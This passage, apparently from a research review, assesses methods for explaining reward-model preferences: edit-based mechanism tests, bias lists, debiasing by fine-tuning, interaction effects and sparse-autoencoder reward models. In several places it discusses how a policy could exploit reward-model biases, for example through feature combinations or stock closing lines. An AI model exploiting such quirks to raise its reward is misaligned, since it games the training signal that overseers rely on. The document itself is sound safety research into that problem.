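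|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 33% | 48% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 28% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 40% | 45% |

DPO with feedback from the edits improved every explainer for every reward model. The advantage over GPT-4o was largest for FsfairX, at about 13 percentage points. For RM-Mistral-7B, the 4-billion-parameter explainer's advantage averaged about 6 points over three training runs, with a margin of about 4.

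The explanations can be informative even when both responses are wrong. In one example, a user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. RM-Mistral-7B scored a worked solution ending in v = 24 above a bare answer of v = 4. The explainer identified the step-by-step working, and removing it lowered the score by 3.6 points. The reward model evidently rewards visible working even when it is wrong.

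### What the failed half implies

Even on FsfairX, 52% of the best explainer's mechanisms failed in at least one direction. About 25% failed in both, and about 27% failed in only one. Some of that 27% may correctly describe an attribute that matters in one response but not in the other. For example, adding headings to a plain response may raise its score, while removing them from a response that also has a numbered list may not lower its score.

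Poor edits may explain other failures. The predefined attributes passed the test in each separate direction only 25% to 30% of the time, less often than random score changes would. The editing model can skip an edit if it finds no suitable small change, and some skipped edits may count as failures.

A mechanism passes if the scores move in the right directions, however slightly. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% of mechanisms would pass in both directions, so 48% is a real but moderate improvement on chance. A placebo edit would give a better baseline.

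The sizes of the changes also vary a great deal. One user asked whether a MacBook has three or four legs. Adding a clarification to the lower-scoring response, which said four, raised its score by 5.6 points, while removing the clarification from the correct response lowered its score by only 0.3. A single weight for "clarifies the context" couldn't predict both changes. The added clarification may also have corrected the mistake. An edit certainly did so in another example, where the mechanism was answering directly before giving context. The user asked why cattle can fly, and the edit added "No—cattle cannot fly" to a response that had said cattle have wings. The score rose by 2.7 points, but the edit had changed the response's accuracy as well as its order.

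He and colleagues also report a *preference prediction accuracy*. A language model read one mechanism and the two responses, and picked the response that fitted the mechanism better. In up to 92% of cases, the reward model had scored that response higher. But the explainer had already read both responses and knew which had won, so this accuracy does not measure prediction on unseen responses. A mechanism such as "uses bullet points" could identify the winner even if bullet points had no effect on the score. A test of prediction would have to use the mechanisms from one set of pairs to forecast the scores in another.

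### From single pairs to recurring patterns and biases

To look for recurring preferences, He and colleagues had the explainer write mechanisms for 100 new pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. A program grouped similar mechanisms, GPT-5.4-mini summarised each group, and GPT-5.5 merged the summaries and removed those that were task-specific or too narrow. Fifteen patterns remained, including explicit structure, concrete examples, friendly rapport and a closing summary.

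Some of the patterns describe opposite preferences. One is that the reward model favours plain answers with little commentary or digression, and another is that it favours answers that add background and broader implications. Both can be true on different prompts, but the list doesn't include the size of each effect or a rule for when it applies. Whether the reward model prefers a short answer or a long one, one of the patterns explains the result, so the list can't be used to predict which answer it will prefer.

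He and colleagues also don't describe removing mechanisms that would have failed the two-way test. At the rates in the table, more than half of the mechanisms behind the 15 patterns would have failed it. Grouping mechanisms may cancel random mistakes, but not ones the explainer makes repeatedly.

They were stricter when looking for biases. They took 50 pairs and kept a mechanism only if the reward model disagreed with people about the pair and the mechanism passed in both directions. For RM-Mistral-7B, GPT-5.5 combined the remaining mechanisms into six possible biases:

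- padding an answer without adding substance
- using formal or prestigious language
- repeating the user's context
- broadening the scope beyond the request
- using more definite wording
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

They did the same for the other two reward models. To correct the biases, they had GPT-4o add one bias at a time to losing responses from an existing preference dataset. They then used GPT-4o again to keep only the pairs in which the winning response was still better and only the losing response had the bias. This left 528 to 811 pairs per reward model. They fine-tuned each model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs, and trained a control model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table gives the scores on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

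| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted mix | JudgeBiasBench: before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted mix did best throughout, and scores on JudgeBench, a general test, changed by less than 2 points. But on RewardHackBench, the ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The advantage of the targeted pairs is clearer on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which barely changed. Training another control on mechanisms that had failed the two-way test would show whether the explanations had to be faithful, or whether almost any way of making losing responses more superficial would have worked as well.

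### Why separate effects don't determine combinations

Flip rates and mechanisms both come from changing one attribute at a time. If a response either has or lacks each of k attributes, there are k separate effects but 2ᵏ combinations. Fifteen attributes have 15 separate effects and 32,768 combinations. Let zᵢ be 1 if the response has attribute i and 0 otherwise. For one prompt and one underlying response, a complete formula for the score has a term for every subset of the attributes:

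r = a₀ + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + … + a₁₂…ₖ z₁z₂…zₖ

An additive account keeps only a₀ and the k separate effects. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which studies language models as judges, makes a similar simplification. Its full design has eight terms for three factors, of which it keeps four and treats the rest as noise. Dropping those terms is reasonable for averaging out the judges' offsets but riskier for a reward model, because a policy can learn to exploit a combination of factors.

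Suppose two attributes add 0.1 points each when used separately but a total of 1.0 when used together, and each appears independently in 5% of the dataset. The average effect of either one is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, so adding the two averages predicts a bonus of 0.28 for the combination. With β at 0.1, that bonus would multiply the odds of using both rather than neither by about 16 at the optimum, but the true multiplier is about 22,000.

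Real reward models have interactions too. In the formatting tests, deleting headings, bold and list markers together lowered the score by 2.4 times the sum of the separate effects. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, notes that changing one factor at a time can't identify interactions. It therefore also examines a complete grid of 24 conditions, with 33,600 responses from seven models.

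Additivity can be tested without a complete grid for all 15 attributes, which would be too large to build. For each response, one could write a plain version, 15 versions with one attribute each, and 105 versions with two. These 121 versions would be enough to estimate each attribute's separate effect and all the pairwise interactions for that response. Doing this for 500 responses would take about 60,000 rewrites. That would cost roughly $70 at the price of the film-review rewrites described earlier, and more for longer texts. One could then write new versions with random sets of attributes and check whether the formula predicts their scores. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor He and colleagues report such a test. Some combinations can't exist, such as an answer that avoids all digression and also adds broader background, but the others would be enough to find large failures.

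### The case for reading the results globally

The repetition in the 15 patterns is some evidence that local explanations already agree well enough to describe a reward model's general tendencies. One could reasonably object that these standards are therefore too strict, since the same behaviours wouldn't keep appearing in explanations of unrelated pairs if the model had no general tendencies. But the explainer was first trained on descriptions from GPT-4o and may reproduce GPT-4o's habits, and GPT-5.5 filtered out task-specific patterns, so the rest were bound to look general.

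Agreement between rewriters would be better evidence, because it makes an effect less likely to come from one model's wording. The effect of triple spaces was similar with all three rewriters. But such checks are rare. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote only with GPT-4o, and He and colleagues only with OpenAI models. In the search for unknown biases, some effects shrank greatly when another company's model made the edits. Even perfect agreement would confirm the effect only on the responses the rewriters edited.

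Successful debiasing is harder to dismiss, because mechanisms found in 50 pairs improved results on separate benchmarks, so at least some of them must apply beyond those pairs. But a better score doesn't show whether the bias is gone or has shifted to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the Llama-based Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

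Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another attribute, even if the true quality of every response is known. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench are both fixed sets, and He and colleagues didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models. The debiasing result is good evidence that the listed mechanisms are real tendencies, but it doesn't show that the list is complete or that the corrected model is safe to optimise.

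A tendency found in one reward model may be absent or reversed in another, as with the preference for length in the tests by Fein and colleagues.

### Looking inside the reward model

Sparse autoencoders, introduced earlier as a way to remove formatting preferences, offer a different route to a global account. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build one into the reward model itself. They train the autoencoder on internal states from the middle layer of a Llama model, discard the later layers, and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

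r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o labels each feature from texts that activate it. The resulting reward model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, so the design didn't reduce accuracy on that test.

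In terms of features, this formula meets all four conditions. It gives the exact score of any response, including one from a trained policy, with no remainder, and the features' effects add up by construction. But finding out which features are active requires running the model. Someone predicting a score from the text alone can use only the feature labels, and Zhang and colleagues don't test whether the labels predict which new responses will activate a feature.

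Their examples give some reason for doubt. The feature labelled "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight and activates on the text "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so a policy could perhaps earn part of the reward for ethics by adding a stock closing line. The feature labelled "Derogatory and offensive" has a negative weight and activates on a fairly mild joke about a bartender.

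The combinatorial problem also recurs in the step from text to features. The features' contributions to the reward add up, but rewriting a response to be friendlier may change dozens of features, and the change may depend on what else the response contains. The effects of length, flattery and formatting on the reward therefore need not be additive.

This is also a new reward model, not an explanation of an existing one. *SAFER* (2025) and the formatting work by Sun and colleagues apply autoencoders to existing reward models. An autoencoder reconstructs the internal state only approximately, so the features no longer account for the exact score. However, researchers can score the reconstructed state for any response a policy writes and compare the result with the original score. The difference directly measures the part of the score that the features leave unexplained, which neither flip rates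 nor written mechanisms can do. Autoencoders therefore come closer to a global account of the computation. But before a developer can use the feature labels to predict scores from the text, the labels must be tested on new responses and combined edits, just as the mechanisms must.
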